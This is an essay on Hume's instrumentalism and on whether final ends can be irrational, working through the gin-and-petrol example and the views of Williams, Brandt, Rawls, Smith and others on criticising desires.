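# Hume's instrumentalism and whether a person's final ends can be irrational

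## Final ends, means and the ways a desire can be criticised

Instrumentalism is a view about practical rationality, the rationality of wanting, choosing and acting as opposed to believing. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) defines it as the view that the choice of means to our ends can be more or less rational, but the ends themselves cannot. Philosophers trace the view to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who held that a desire can be contrary to reason only through a false belief. Hardly anyone denies that taking suitable means to one's ends is part of being rational. The dispute is over whether the ends can also be rational or irrational, and it matters for morality. *Instrumental Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) points out that acting morally may sometimes serve none of a person's ends, and that if instrumentalists are right, she could then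 refuse to act morally without being irrational.

Much of the vocabulary comes out of one small case. The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic. The bottle in front of him holds petrol. He believes that it holds gin, so he wants to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it. People do make this mistake. A New Zealand newspaper report, the Evening Post's *A Fatal Drink* (1945), describes the inquest on a 28-year-old sergeant, just back from the war, who picked up a gin bottle in the kitchen at a party, drank some of what was in it and died within a week. (His friends spoke of petrol. The medical evidence pointed to carbon tetrachloride, a solvent.)

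The man in Williams's example wants to drink gin and wants to drink what is in this bottle, two desires we would not normally distinguish. The second desire is instrumental, meaning that he has it only because he believes satisfying it will lead to something else he wants. If he learned that the bottle contained petrol, he would lose that desire, but his desire for gin would not change.

The gin may also be a means. Perhaps he wants it in order to relax, and wants to relax in order to sleep. But if someone keeps asking him what he wants each thing for, he eventually runs out of answers. The last thing he names is a final end, something he wants for its own sake. To keep things simple, we can assume he wants the gin for its own sake.

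Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, makes the same distinction with water instead of gin. A thirsty person wants a drink, and wants to turn on the tap because she wants a drink. Hubin adds that a desire is classified by what it depends on now, not by how it began. He imagines someone who has so often turned a tap and then enjoyed a cool drink that she now wants to turn taps for its own sake. Her desire began as a desire for a means, but turning taps is now one of her final ends.

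*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 2012) separates the contrast between final and instrumental goods from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, which people often confuse with it. Roughly, "final" describes how someone values a thing, and "intrinsic" describes where its value comes from. Calling turning taps a woman's final end therefore describes how she wants it, but leaves open whether it is worth wanting.

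### Four complaints

People call a desire irrational on at least four grounds: it rests on a false belief, it does not fit the person's other attitudes, there is no reason to want the thing, or wanting it is immoral or imprudent. The example of the man with the bottle can illustrate each of these with small changes.

In Williams's version of the story, the complaint is that the man's belief is false. Even here "irrational" is a strong word, since a gin bottle is fairly good evidence that the contents are gin, and Williams grants that the man acts rationally relative to what he believes. The word fits better when the belief is itself silly, as in Hubin's example of wanting to wear a garlic necklace because of an irrational belief in vampires. Friends often correct each other's false beliefs. Hubin describes a friend who knows little about finance, wants only to make as much money as possible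 on the stock market, and thinks well of the company Megamotors, whose shares he knows will crash. It would be perverse of him to recommend the shares just because she believes in the company. She wants advice on how to get rich, so he takes her end as given and uses his own better information.

In another version of the case, the bottle holds gin and the man knows it. He intends to stay sober tonight and believes he will manage this only if he decides to leave the bottle shut, but he does not make that decision. His beliefs may all be true, but his attitudes are incoherent. A similar problem can arise among desires alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes someone whose desire for leisure interferes with her professional success, which matters more to her.

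Now suppose the bottle does contain petrol, and the man knows this and still wants to drink it. He wants to drink it for its own sake, not as a medicine, to win a bet or to impress anyone. He knows what petrol does to a stomach and does not mind. He has no false belief and, by stipulation, no other desire that the petrol would frustrate. Many people will still feel that something is badly wrong with him, and they are likely to say that there is no reason to want such a thing.

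In the final case, the man again has gin, which he enjoys, but he has to drive his daughter home in an hour. He has some reason to want the drink, but wanting it enough to go ahead is immoral, because he may harm her, and imprudent, because he may harm himself. Williams counts "cruel", "selfish" and "imprudent" among the things one can sensibly say to a person, and thinks that a critic who adds "irrational" is making a further charge and needs to explain it. The British philosopher Philippa Foot similarly wrote that one can convict a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it of villainy, but not of inconsistency. Worsnip, in *Immorality and Irrationality*, agrees with her about the inconsistency, but he thinks that gross immorality does go against a person's reasons, except in cases of innocent ignorance.

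An imprudent act can also be morally admirable. Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics* retells Derek Parfit's case of someone who knowingly chooses a painful death to save several other people. The choice is bad for the chooser, so a rational egoist, who thinks each person has most reason to do whatever makes her own life go best, must call it irrational. An instrumentalist need not, because people's ends can include the lives of others. But their ends can also leave out their own future, which makes imprudence an awkward subject for instrumentalists.

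An instrumentalist fully accepts the complaint about false belief, but when it succeeds, it removes the desire for what is in the bottle, not the desire for gin. She also accepts the complaint about fit, at least where someone intends an end and will not take a means that he himself thinks necessary. Instrumentalists disagree about how much more fit a person's desires and preferences must show. But this complaint is about a combination of attitudes. The man who intends to stay sober can repair the combination by deciding to leave the bottle shut or by giving up on staying sober, and considerations of fit alone do not determine which he should do.

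The instrumentalist rejects the complaint that there is no reason to want something when it is made against a final end. She can accept it against a means, since "there is no reason to drink that" may only mean that drinking it won't get the man any gin. She can also fully agree that the man is immoral or imprudent, and strongly dislike him, while still denying that he is irrational. But if he himself cares about his daughter or his future, he may be frustrating one of his own ends, and the complaint becomes that his desire conflicts with that end.

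### Coherence and reasons

A desire can be criticised by two standards, which the word "rational" tends to blur. A person is rationally coherent when their beliefs, desires and intentions fit together, whatever their content. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of wanting or doing something. Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, doubts that anyone can define a reason more helpfully than that, because "counts in favour of" is just another way of saying "is a reason for". He gives examples instead. The fact that calling an ambulance might save someone's life, for instance, is a reason to call one.

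Reasons depend on the facts, and coherence depends on what is in the person's head, so a person can have one without the other. Parfit imagines falsely believing that his hotel is on fire. It may then be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to jump. Conversely, a patient who doesn't know that a dangerous treatment would save her life has most reason to take it, but it would be irrational for her to do so. Like the hotel guest, the man who pours petrol into his tonic has coherent attitudes but no reason to drink what is in the glass.

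Judging whether someone's attitudes are coherent takes little knowledge of the world. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip consider someone who intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam to do so, and does not intend to take it. Anyone can see the fault without knowing anything else about her. But to judge whether she has good reason to go to medical school, one would need to know her chances, the costs, whether she would enjoy being a doctor, and so on.

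Kiesewetter and Worsnip use "structural rationality" for coherence and "substantive rationality" for responding properly to reasons. They note that some philosophers, including John Broome, count only coherence as rationality. Part of the dispute about final ends is therefore verbal. Someone who uses the word as Broome does can agree that the man who wants petrol for its own sake has every reason not to want it, without calling him irrational. The rest of the dispute is about whether any reason against a final end can hold regardless of what else the person wants.

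### Where reasons come from

On a desire-based theory, all reasons for action come from what a person wants, or would want after informed deliberation. In the simpler version Parfit describes, a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it might help to fulfil one of his present desires. In the version that includes deliberation, he has a reason if and only if he would be motivated to do it if he knew the relevant facts and thought the matter through. On a value-based theory, reasons come from facts that make things worth wanting. Parfit held a value-based theory, but he conceded that desire-based theories were more widely accepted, and that economists and other social scientists often define rationality in terms of desires.

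The two theories usually lead to much the same recommendations, because most of what people want is in some way worth having. The man's desire for gin can matter even on a value-based theory, since he will enjoy the drink if he gets it and may find it distracting to go without. But the enjoyment and the distraction then supply the reason, rather than the desire itself. The theories can also differ on how strong a reason is. On most desire-based theories, its strength depends on how much the person wants the thing, while on value-based theories it depends on how much the thing is worth achieving.

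The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on instrumental rationality describes a case on which desire-based and value-based theories disagree. A madman wants to set off a nuclear war for its own sake, more than he wants anything else, and he intends to do it. He knows that he will succeed if he forms the intention to press a certain button and fail if he does not, so he forms it. He has made no mistake about the facts, and both theorists can agree that his attitudes cohere with each other and with everything else he wants. On the entry's account of the options, a desire-based theorist has to say that he ought to intend to press the button, though she can add that everyone else ought to stop him, given what they want. A value-based theorist will presumably say that the madman ought not to intend this, because a nuclear war is not worth bringing about and his desire for one does not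 change that.

Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, distinguishes instrumentalism, a claim about which principles of rationality there are, from the desire-based theory, a claim about what people have reason to do, though the two are often treated as a single view. A desire-based theorist can even allow reasons for final ends. Way suggests that wanting pleasure may give someone a reason to want friendship for its own sake, since wanting friendship in that way is itself a means to pleasure. A philosopher who shares Broome's use of "rational" could hold that rationality is only coherence while also believing that reasons come from values.

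Instrumentalists hold that nothing a person wants for its own sake is contrary to reason merely because of what it is. Reason can therefore correct only her beliefs, her choice of means and the way her attitudes fit together. Their opponents hold that some things are worth wanting and others are not, regardless of what anyone wants, and that a person makes a mistake if her final ends don't reflect this. Chappell compares this mistake to believing something against the evidence.

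Anyone who acts for another person, whether a broker, a nurse or an AI assistant, has to decide which of that person's desires are open to correction and which to take as given. An assistant might correct only the desires that conflict with the person's own standards. If final ends cannot be irrational, this approach may cover everything that reason could correct. If they can be, the assistant will sometimes serve an end that the person has no reason to have.

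## Hume's argument that reason cannot condemn a passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a few pages of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume tries to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion over what to do. He rejects the common idea that reason and passion are at war in us and that people are virtuous to the extent that reason wins. Wright (2009), in *Motivation*, finds this idea in Plato's *Republic*, which describes a civil war of the soul, and in Samuel Clarke, a follower of Newton who blamed every vice on some unreasonable appetite or ungoverned passion.

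Hume counts desire and aversion as passions, along with anger, grief, joy, hope and fear. Wanting something for its own sake is therefore a passion, and if no passion can be contrary to reason, no final end can be either.

### Reasoning and indifference

Hume divides reasoning into demonstration, which concerns relations among ideas, as in arithmetic, and probable reasoning, which concerns causes and effects and relies on experience. Arithmetic alone doesn't motivate anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and he would have no motive to do so if he had no use for the total. So demonstration affects what people do only through their beliefs about causes and effects.

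Those beliefs do not move anyone by themselves either. Someone who expects pleasure or pain from a thing feels drawn to it or averse to it, and the feeling extends to whatever she thinks will bring the thing about. Reasoning finds the causes, but the prospect of pleasure or pain moves her to act. A man who concludes from the label that a bottle holds gin will leave it on the shelf if he doesn't care about gin or about anything gin could get him.

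This seems right about labels on bottles, but the expectation of pain is itself a belief, and people often reach it by reasoning. A woman who works out that a berry will make her ill may at once stop wanting to eat it. Persu, in *Instrumentelle Rationalität und Skeptizismus*, reports some relevant observations by the philosopher Kieran Setiya. Elsewhere in the Treatise, Hume writes that belief gives an idea the same sort of influence on the passions that a present impression has. He also explains how love gives rise to benevolence by the mind's "original constitution", which is not a further desire. So Hume does not seem to hold that every new desire grows out of an older one. He does deny that the step from believing to wanting is reasoning. Sinhababu (2009), who defends a modern version of Hume's theory of motivation, prefers a stricter rule, on which reasoning can produce a new desire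 only if an existing desire went into it. Without that rule, he thinks, reason would seem to govern the passions.

Hume's premise is that all reasoning is either demonstration or reasoning about matters of fact. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, calls this a terrible premise to use here. Anyone who thinks that people can reason their way to an intention will say that practical reasoning is a third kind, and so has no reason to accept that Hume's two kinds are the only ones.

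Korsgaard (1986) makes a related complaint in *Skepticism about practical reason*. She argues that doubts about whether reason can move people presuppose doubts about whether reason requires anything of them. Suppose it were a principle of reason not to drink petrol for its own sake. Being rational would then partly consist in responding to that principle, so anyone it did not move would to that extent be irrational, and the existence of such people would not count against the principle. So Hume cannot show that there are no such principles just by pointing out that bare reasoning leaves people unmoved.

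Hume infers that reason alone cannot prevent a volition, an act of will, from his claim that it cannot produce one. He argues that only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and that this impulse would have moved the person if it had acted alone. If reason could stop someone from reaching for a bottle, it could also make her reach for one, which he has just argued it cannot do. He then draws his best-known conclusion, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

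The inference relies on a picture of the mind as a place where forces push against each other, but something can stop a motion without being able to start one, as a brake does with a cart. Reason can stop a desire in a similar way. Hume writes a little later that his longing for a fruit ceases once someone convinces him that it does not taste good. He would not call this opposition, because the desire ends without a struggle once the belief it depends on is gone. That distinction is fair, but it means that reason can end quite a lot of passions without "opposing" them.

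Even if reasoning never exerts any force against a desire, it does not follow that reason cannot criticise the desire. A spelling rule exerts no force on anyone's hand, yet people still misspell words. Similarly, if there is a reason not to drink petrol, a man who feels no pull from it can still go against it. Hume needs a separate argument to get from "reason cannot restrain this desire" to "this desire is not contrary to reason", and he gives one.

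### Passions as original existences

Hume calls a passion an "original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything. The belief that a bottle holds gin represents the bottle, and it is false if the bottle holds something else. But Hume claims that when he is angry, his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall does. He takes contradiction to be a disagreement between an idea and the thing it copies. Since a passion is not a copy, it cannot be contrary to truth or reason.

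Hume repeats the argument in the third book of the Treatise, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, and spells out its premises. Reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood. Truth and falsehood consist in agreement or disagreement with the relations of ideas or with matters of fact. Passions, volitions and actions cannot agree or disagree with either, so none of them can be contrary to reason. They cannot conform to reason either, which people tend to forget, so wanting to drink water is no more reasonable than wanting to drink petrol.

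Hume's comparison of passions with height is hard to accept because a passion, unlike a height, can be directed at something. A woman may be angry with her brother about the car he sold, and the man in Williams's example has a desire for gin. Hume's own descriptions of the passions fit these examples better than his official account does. Schmidt, in *Hume and the Unity of Reasons*, points out that Hume elsewhere says the object of benevolence is another person and its end is that person's interest.

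Millgram thinks Hume denied the obvious fact that desires represent things because of his theory of how thoughts get their content. On this theory, an idea represents a thing by resembling it and deriving from it, much as a picture might. Someone can imagine a golden mountain, believe in one or want one, and the picture is the same each time, so Hume has to explain the difference some other way. He can't add a mark to the picture, because that would change what it depicts. If you write "belief" across the top of a painted landscape, the painting now shows a landscape with writing in the sky. He can vary the picture's brightness, which he calls its vivacity, and he makes beliefs brighter than imaginings. But desire has no place on this scale, since more evidence makes a belief more vivid and never turns it into a desire. So Hume took desires off the scale by denying that they represent anything.

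This is a reconstruction, but there is some evidence for it. In an appendix to the Treatise, Hume admitted that he was wrong to think that ideas of the same object can differ only in vivacity. Millgram notes that Hume's later *Enquiry* on morals contains no successor to the argument about original existences. He concludes that present-day philosophers, who do not share Hume's theory of content, cannot use the argument even in modified form.

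That last step may not follow. A defender of Hume can grant that desires have objects and claim only that they are not meant to match how the world is, which is roughly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his point. A man who believes there is gin in the house when there is none has made a mistake, but if he only wants there to be gin, his desire is just unsatisfied. This version of the argument doesn't rely on mental pictures, and it is hard to deny for plain desires.

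The case of anger is less clear. Suppose a man rages for an hour because his sister ate the last biscuit. He is right that she ate it, and he has no false beliefs about her motives. Most people would say that his anger is out of proportion to what she did, which sounds like a way of getting something wrong. Hume has to say either that the anger is not contrary to reason or that it involves a false judgment we have not identified.

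A state that is neither true nor false may still be open to criticism. Inferences, for example, are neither true nor false, yet some are terrible. Hume could answer that a bad inference is bad because it leads away from the truth, and so still falls under his definition of reason. But that answer does not cover conflicting intentions. Suppose a woman intends to be in Edinburgh at noon and also intends to be in London at noon, and knows that she can't do both. Her beliefs are all true and neither intention has a truth value, yet something is plainly wrong with her plans.

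The argument depends heavily on how Hume defines reason. If reason is only the discovery of truth and falsehood, his conclusion follows almost immediately. Millgram asks why anyone who takes practical reasoning seriously should accept a definition that excludes the process of correctly arriving at new desires and intentions. An opponent might even accept the definition and still reject the conclusion, because on a value-based theory there are truths about what is worth wanting, and reason might discover them. The desire to drink petrol would then conflict with the truth that there is no reason to want to drink it, even though the desire itself would not be false.

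Hume has a reply of sorts, though he aims it at people who think that reason discovers right and wrong. If it did, Hume argues, right and wrong would have to consist either in some relation or in some matter of fact. He allows only four relations that can be strictly proved: resemblance, contrariety, degrees in quality, and proportions in quantity or number. All of these hold among things that cannot do wrong. A sapling that outgrows and kills its parent oak stands in the same relations to it as a murderous child does to a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. If someone suggests that the wrongness lies in some other relation, Hume answers that he can't reply until they tell him what it is.

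Someone who shares Parfit's view of reasons can at least propose a relation of the kind Hume asks for, that of counting in favour. It holds between a fact and a possible act or attitude, and a sapling cannot kill an oak on purpose, so the relation does not hold in its case. But Parfit doubted that anyone could explain this relation in other terms, and a follower of Hume will suspect that he has only supplied a label. Hume also demands a proof, in advance of experience, that such a relation would move every rational mind that perceived it. A value-based theorist can refuse to give one, since people sometimes see that they have a reason and fail to care. The two sides are then arguing about whether any reasons hold independently of what people want, and the claim that passions represent nothing does not settle that question.

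### What Hume lets people call unreasonable

Hume allows us to call a fear or desire unreasonable in two cases. The passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, like a fear of vampires. Or a person acting on the passion may choose means that won't work, because she is wrong about what causes what. Hume later combines both cases in the example of a man who wants a fruit that looks delicious from a distance but tastes disagreeable, and who tries to reach it in a way that will not succeed. Hume counts two errors here and insists that no third could ever enter into our reasonings about actions.

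Hume then partly retracts this. Strictly speaking, he says, only the judgment is unreasonable, and calling the passion unreasonable is a "figurative and improper way of speaking". On this account, the man who mistook petrol for gin had a false belief, but nothing was wrong with what he wanted. If someone knows how the disagreeable fruit tastes and how to reach it, and still wants it, Hume can find no error in his wanting it.

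Hume illustrates how far this goes with three preferences that he says are not contrary to reason: preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, choosing his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness, and preferring what he acknowledges to be his lesser good to his greater. Because he acknowledges that the good is lesser, we cannot explain this last preference by saying that he has misjudged which good is greater. He adds that a trivial good can produce the stronger desire in the same way that a one-pound weight, suitably placed, can lift a hundred pounds. The comparison explains how such preferences are possible, but it bears on whether they are sensible only for someone who already agrees with Hume that there is no such question.

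Hume holds that actions can be laudable or blameable even though they cannot be reasonable or unreasonable. He can therefore condemn, as harshly as anyone else, a man who prefers the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

The example of total ruin also separates Hume from the desire-based theories now called Humean. Suppose that the man who ruins himself for a stranger wants, on balance and at the moment he chooses, not to be ruined. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a desire-based theorist can criticise his choice as unreasonable because it goes against his strongest desires. Hume can call it unreasonable only if the man is mistaken about the facts.

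### Calm passions

Hume holds that reason never opposes passion, and he explains why it often seems to. Some passions cause very little disturbance in the mind, and people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. His examples are benevolence, resentment, love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. Reasoning also involves little feeling, so people who judge by how things feel mistake calm passions for reason. For example, a man badly wants another drink, remembers that he has to drive his daughter home, and puts the glass down. Hume would say that a calm desire has overcome an intense one, though it is natural to credit the man's reason.

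A calm passion can be strong. In Jonathan Bennett's modern-English version of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (2008), Hume explains that once a passion has become a settled habit, it overrides everything else in the mind and can direct a person's actions without causing any agitation he can feel. Strength of mind is the tendency of a person's calm passions to prevail over the violent ones, and nobody has it all the time. Wright adds that Hume counted moral feelings among the calm passions. So the inner conflict that Plato and Clarke described is real, but it is a conflict between passions.

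This would explain why people believe in a contest between reason and passion even if there were none, but it does not show that there is none. If reason did sometimes quietly oppose a desire, putting down the glass would feel the same.

The general appetite for good is also somewhat suspect. If a person desires whatever she judges to be good, and her desire changes when her judgment does, then judgment has most of the influence over desire that Hume's opponents attributed to reason. Hume can reconcile this appetite with his view of reason because he more or less equates good and evil with pleasure and pain. A person who judges that something is good is then predicting how it will feel, which is ordinary reasoning about causes. This will not satisfy those who think that judgments of what is good can concern more than pleasure and pain.

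### Whether Hume was an instrumentalist

Instrumentalists hold that reason can judge means, but it is hard to see how Hume could accept even this if passions, volitions and actions can never be contrary to reason. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton, Millgram and Korsgaard, have concluded that he was not an instrumentalist. On their sceptical reading, he denied that practical reason exists.

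Millgram reaches this reading by asking what Hume's arguments would prove if they worked. Each would prove that reasoning never ends in a practical conclusion, including one about means. He gives the example of a man who wants a persimmon and knows he can get one from the top of the refrigerator. The man has no competing desires, yet he forms no desire or intention to fetch it. An instrumentalist should find this irrational. Hume, on the sceptical reading, finds no mistake in it, since the man's beliefs are all true. People usually come to want the means to what they want, but this is a fact about their psychology and not a requirement of reason. The reading also fits Hume's image of reason as the slave of the passions. If reason could require a person who wants the persimmon to want to walk to the refrigerator, it would be giving orders to the passions.

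Hampton's version of the argument, as Persu reports it, concerns reason's authority over action. Hume lets reason calculate which means lead to which ends, but he doesn't hold that reason obliges anyone to act on the result. He can call people who ignore it imprudent, but Hampton says that this doesn't amount to calling them mistaken, and a charge of irrationality requires a mistake.

Setiya objects by comparing this with Hume's view of induction. Hume argued that reason does not determine us to infer the future from the past, but never concluded that we should stop doing so. Similarly, he can deny that reason takes us from beliefs to desires and still think that we make the transition well or badly. On Persu's account of Setiya, the standards for making it well are those of virtue, and the virtues include prudence, temperance, frugality, industry and enterprise. The man who leaves his persimmon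 on the refrigerator presumably lacks industry. Setiya calls the resulting view a radical anti-instrumentalism, because it implies that the quality of practical thinking depends partly on what the thinking is about. Someone without the virtues falls short however efficiently he gets what he wants. Persu finds this reading more convincing than Hampton's.

The text seems to favour the sceptics on what Hume meant by "reason", and Setiya has a good case that Hume had other standards for judging how people move from thought to action. But these standards can be applied to ends as well as means, and Hume does not present them as findings of reason. Neither reading yields the Hume whom instrumentalists usually cite, for whom reason governs the means and has nothing to say about the ends. Some of his heirs admit as much. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, describes Humean theories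 of practical rationality as descendants of Hume's view, and adds that Hume himself seems to have had nothing one could call a theory of practical rationality. (A passage in the later *Enquiry* looks more instrumentalist, and Millgram suggests that Hume may have changed his mind.)

Whatever Hume thought, his account is a poor guide to instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells John Broome's example of another hotel fire, in which the hotel really is burning and the guest knows it. He intends to live, and he knows that he will escape only if he intends to go through the open window. But he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the flames kill him. He clearly fails to take the means to his end, yet he has no false belief for Hume to criticise.

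Hume might answer that the man can't really have wanted to live. If people know calm desires chiefly by their effects, a desire with no effects seems doubtful. But grief, rage, depression and distraction sometimes keep people from doing what they know they must do to get what they want. It would be strange to tell a depressed man who missed the deadline to apply for a job that he never wanted it.

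In the converse case, a driver intends to get to Memphis and believes, on what he takes to be conclusive evidence, that staying on highway 95N will take him there. He stays on it, but the belief is false. His attitudes are fully coherent, yet he has chosen means that are insufficient for his end. This is one of the two cases in which Hume lets people speak of unreasonableness, even if the blame strictly falls on the belief. By Hume's test, then, the driver can be called unreasonable, but the singing guest cannot.

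An instrumentalist will want to reverse both verdicts, and she can do so by requiring that people's intentions fit their beliefs about means. But the singing guest believes nothing false. If she calls him irrational, she gives up the principle that only what is false can be contrary to reason, which was Hume's ground for putting final ends beyond criticism. She can still limit rational criticism to the fit between a person's attitudes, but she needs an argument other than Hume's for that limit. Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, doubts that there is one, because she thinks nobody is required to take the means to an end unless there are also principles about which ends to adopt.

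## What modern instrumentalists can criticise in a person's desires

An instrumentalist who exempts final ends from criticism can still find fault with much of what people want. People want most things as means, and they are often wrong about what those things will bring about. They also misjudge their own ends, because they imagine them inaccurately or have never considered how they affect one another. Several modern philosophers have tried to determine how many of these errors a critic can correct by appealing only to what the person already cares about.

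### Williams's route from existing motives

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams begins with the simplest desire-based rule, that a person has a reason to do whatever will serve one of his desires. On this rule, a man who wants gin and mistakes a bottle of petrol for it seems to have a reason to drink the petrol. Williams finds that very odd to say. The man's desire would explain why he drank, but Williams also wants an account of what it makes sense for him to do, so he changes the rule. A desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, as the man's desire to drink what is in the bottle does. It also gives no reason for an act if the person is wrong to think that the act will satisfy it, as the man is about his desire for gin.

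On the corrected rule, people can be wrong about their own reasons. The man thinks he has a reason to drink, but he has none. If there is real gin in the cupboard behind him, he may have a reason to open it and not know that he does. Williams adds that the unknown fact has to bear fairly directly on what the person is doing. Otherwise we would say only that he would have a reason if he knew.

Williams allows people to reason not only from appetites but also from loyalties, emotional habits, long-term projects and tendencies to value some things over others. Many of these motives concern other people. He also allows many more kinds of reasoning than the search for causes. A woman who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would count as one. If she wants two things, she can arrange to have one after the other, or work out which she cares about more. She may also imagine a prospect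 in more detail and stop wanting it, or start wanting something new. Williams later summed up his view by saying that a person has a reason to do something only if he could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from the motives he already has. He calls such reasons internal, as opposed to external reasons, which would hold whatever the person's motives were.

Williams's account excludes some reasons that most people believe in. Suppose a man needs medicine but doesn't care about his health, no false belief explains his indifference, and he could not reason his way to caring. Williams says this man has no reason, in the internal sense, to take the medicine. He also stresses that we seldom know all this about anyone. When we tell a man who seems indifferent to his health that he has a reason to take his medicine, we may well suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

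Williams takes a case that does not raise that suspicion from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave. Owen comes from a family of soldiers and hates everything about military life. His relatives insist that he has a reason to join the army, and they would still insist on this if they learned that nothing he cares about could lead him to join.

Williams thinks it very plausible that all claims of this kind are false. A reason for acting must be able to explain someone's action, and the family tradition explains nothing Owen does while he doesn't care about it. If he came to believe that the tradition was a reason to enlist, it could help explain his enlisting, but he would then have a motive. Williams therefore asks what Owen would come to believe. His best answer is that Owen would believe that if he deliberated rationally, he would want to enlist, whatever his motives were at the start. But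 Owen has no motive to deliberate from, and if he had one, the reason would already have been internal.

Williams's argument assumes that a person can come to appreciate a reason properly only by reasoning from what he already wants. John McDowell replied that the person might instead come to appreciate it through something more like a conversion, and still see the matter correctly. A follower of Williams will ask what makes the later view correct, and a value-based theorist will answer that some things are worth doing. Either side seems unlikely to persuade the other this way.

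*The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* tries to refute Williams's view without assuming that external reasons exist. It blames the notion of a rationally sound deliberative route. The trouble may lie in what soundness requires. If a route is sound whenever it contains no false belief or error in reasoning, someone with vile motives can soundly reach vile conclusions, which Williams may be willing to accept. If soundness requires more, the extra standard needs a source other than the person's motives, and Williams would have to explain why it applies to someone who doesn't care about it.

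### Desires that survive the facts

Michael Smith, in *Ethics and the A Priori*, takes Williams to be saying that a person's reasons depend on her idealised desires, meaning those she would have if we improved her in some way. Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, gave an unusually exact account of the improvement in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. On his account, a desire is rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it, and irrational if it would not survive. Hubin's example is a desire to have children, which would be irrational if it could not withstand repeated thoughts of dirty nappies, sleepless nights and endless squabbles.

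Brandt's test goes further than Hume because final ends can fail it too. Suppose a man dislikes all forms of fun for their own sake because his parents punished him for playing when he was a boy. He may have no false belief about what will happen if he joins a game. But if he kept reminding himself that nobody punishes adults for playing, the dislike might fade, and Brandt would then call it irrational. The test uses only facts and logic, so nobody has to tell him that play is worth wanting.

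That is also the weakness of the test, because a desire can fade for reasons unrelated to its merits. Hubin imagines a man who wants tripe for dinner but would lose his appetite if he dwelt on where tripe comes from. His squeamishness seems to give him no reason to order something else, since he will enjoy the meal as long as he isn't thinking about stomachs. In another of Hubin's examples, a woman wants to spend her life with a man, but her desire would not survive learning every thought he has ever had. Since she will never learn them, this seems to give her no reason to leave him.

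Hubin distinguishes these cases from that of his friend who wanted shares in Megamotors. She wanted the shares only to make money, so she should lose that desire when she learns that they will crash. The relevant question is therefore whether a desire *should* survive knowledge of the facts. For an instrumental desire, we can answer it by looking at the end the desire serves. For a final end, Brandt can say only whether it *would* survive. Reflection may also fail to correct a faulty desire. Someone who grew up poor may crave luxury even more when she thinks about her childhood.

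Brandt's test also produces new desires, and Hubin doubts that these create reasons. A woman who wants pleasure may not know that she would love skydiving, and vivid information would make her want to try it. But if we take her ends as given and correct only her beliefs, she already has a reason to skydive before she gets the information, because it would give her the pleasure she wants.

John Rawls proposed a related test for whole plans of life in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which he called deliberative rationality. The rational plan for a person is the one she would choose, after careful reflection, as the best way to realise her more fundamental desires if she knew the relevant facts and had considered what each plan would be like to carry out. Rawls accepted that this test could have strange results. He imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and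 concluded that if nothing can change the man, a rational plan for him will centre on counting grass. Fehige lists Rawls's discussion among broadly instrumentalist accounts of rationality, though he warns that some items on his list are borderline.

A man who knowingly wants petrol for its own sake passes both tests if he still wants it when he vividly understands what it does to him. Information can change a person's final ends only if that person is disposed to respond to it.

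### Smith's demand for unity

Smith's own standard is stricter. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) revisits the ways in which *The Moral Problem*, published thirty years earlier, allowed reasoned criticism of what people want for its own sake. One of his criticisms develops Williams's remarks on imagination. If a person takes pleasure in imagining something because of what it is like in itself, but is not disposed to bring it about, his feelings and motives fail to cohere. Smith also held that a person's desires should be suitably general and belong to a maximally coherent and unified set.

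*Why Prefer a System of Desires?* (Hills 2008), a student essay on one of Smith's earlier papers, quotes his account of how people apply this standard. They test a desire by trying to fit its object into "a more coherent and unified desiderative profile and evaluative outlook". A woman who wants her sister's and her neighbour's children to do well might come to see these desires as cases of a more general one, and begin to care about children she has never met. She will be inclined to drop a desire that she can't connect with anything else.

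Hills replies that rational people need not tidy up their desires in this way. He imagines liking greyhounds because they are strong, poodles because they are elegant and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. He could come to love dogs in general, which would commit him to liking Scottish terriers, but he would not be irrational if he didn't. Conflicting desires are not always a fault either. Someone with five dollars may want to give all of it to each of two charities. That person has to choose one, but would be no better for losing the desire to help the other.

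Smith compares the unity of desires with the unity of beliefs, but the comparison needs support. We prefer theories that explain many things at once partly because we think they are more likely to be true. If desires can't be correct or incorrect, as Hume thought, it isn't obvious what unifying them would achieve. A person might find unified ends easier to live with, but on an instrumentalist view that gives her a reason to unify them only if she wants an easier life.

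In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith takes up the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that many mental states have conditions under which they are correct. A belief is correct when it is true, trust is correct when the person is trustworthy, and a desire is correct when its object is desirable. A reason for a desire is then evidence that its object is desirable. If this is right, people can be mistaken about their final ends much as they can be mistaken about anything else. How far this departs from Hume depends on what "desirable" means. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith explained it as what people would want for its own sake if their desires were immune to reasoned criticism, so that account still started from desires.

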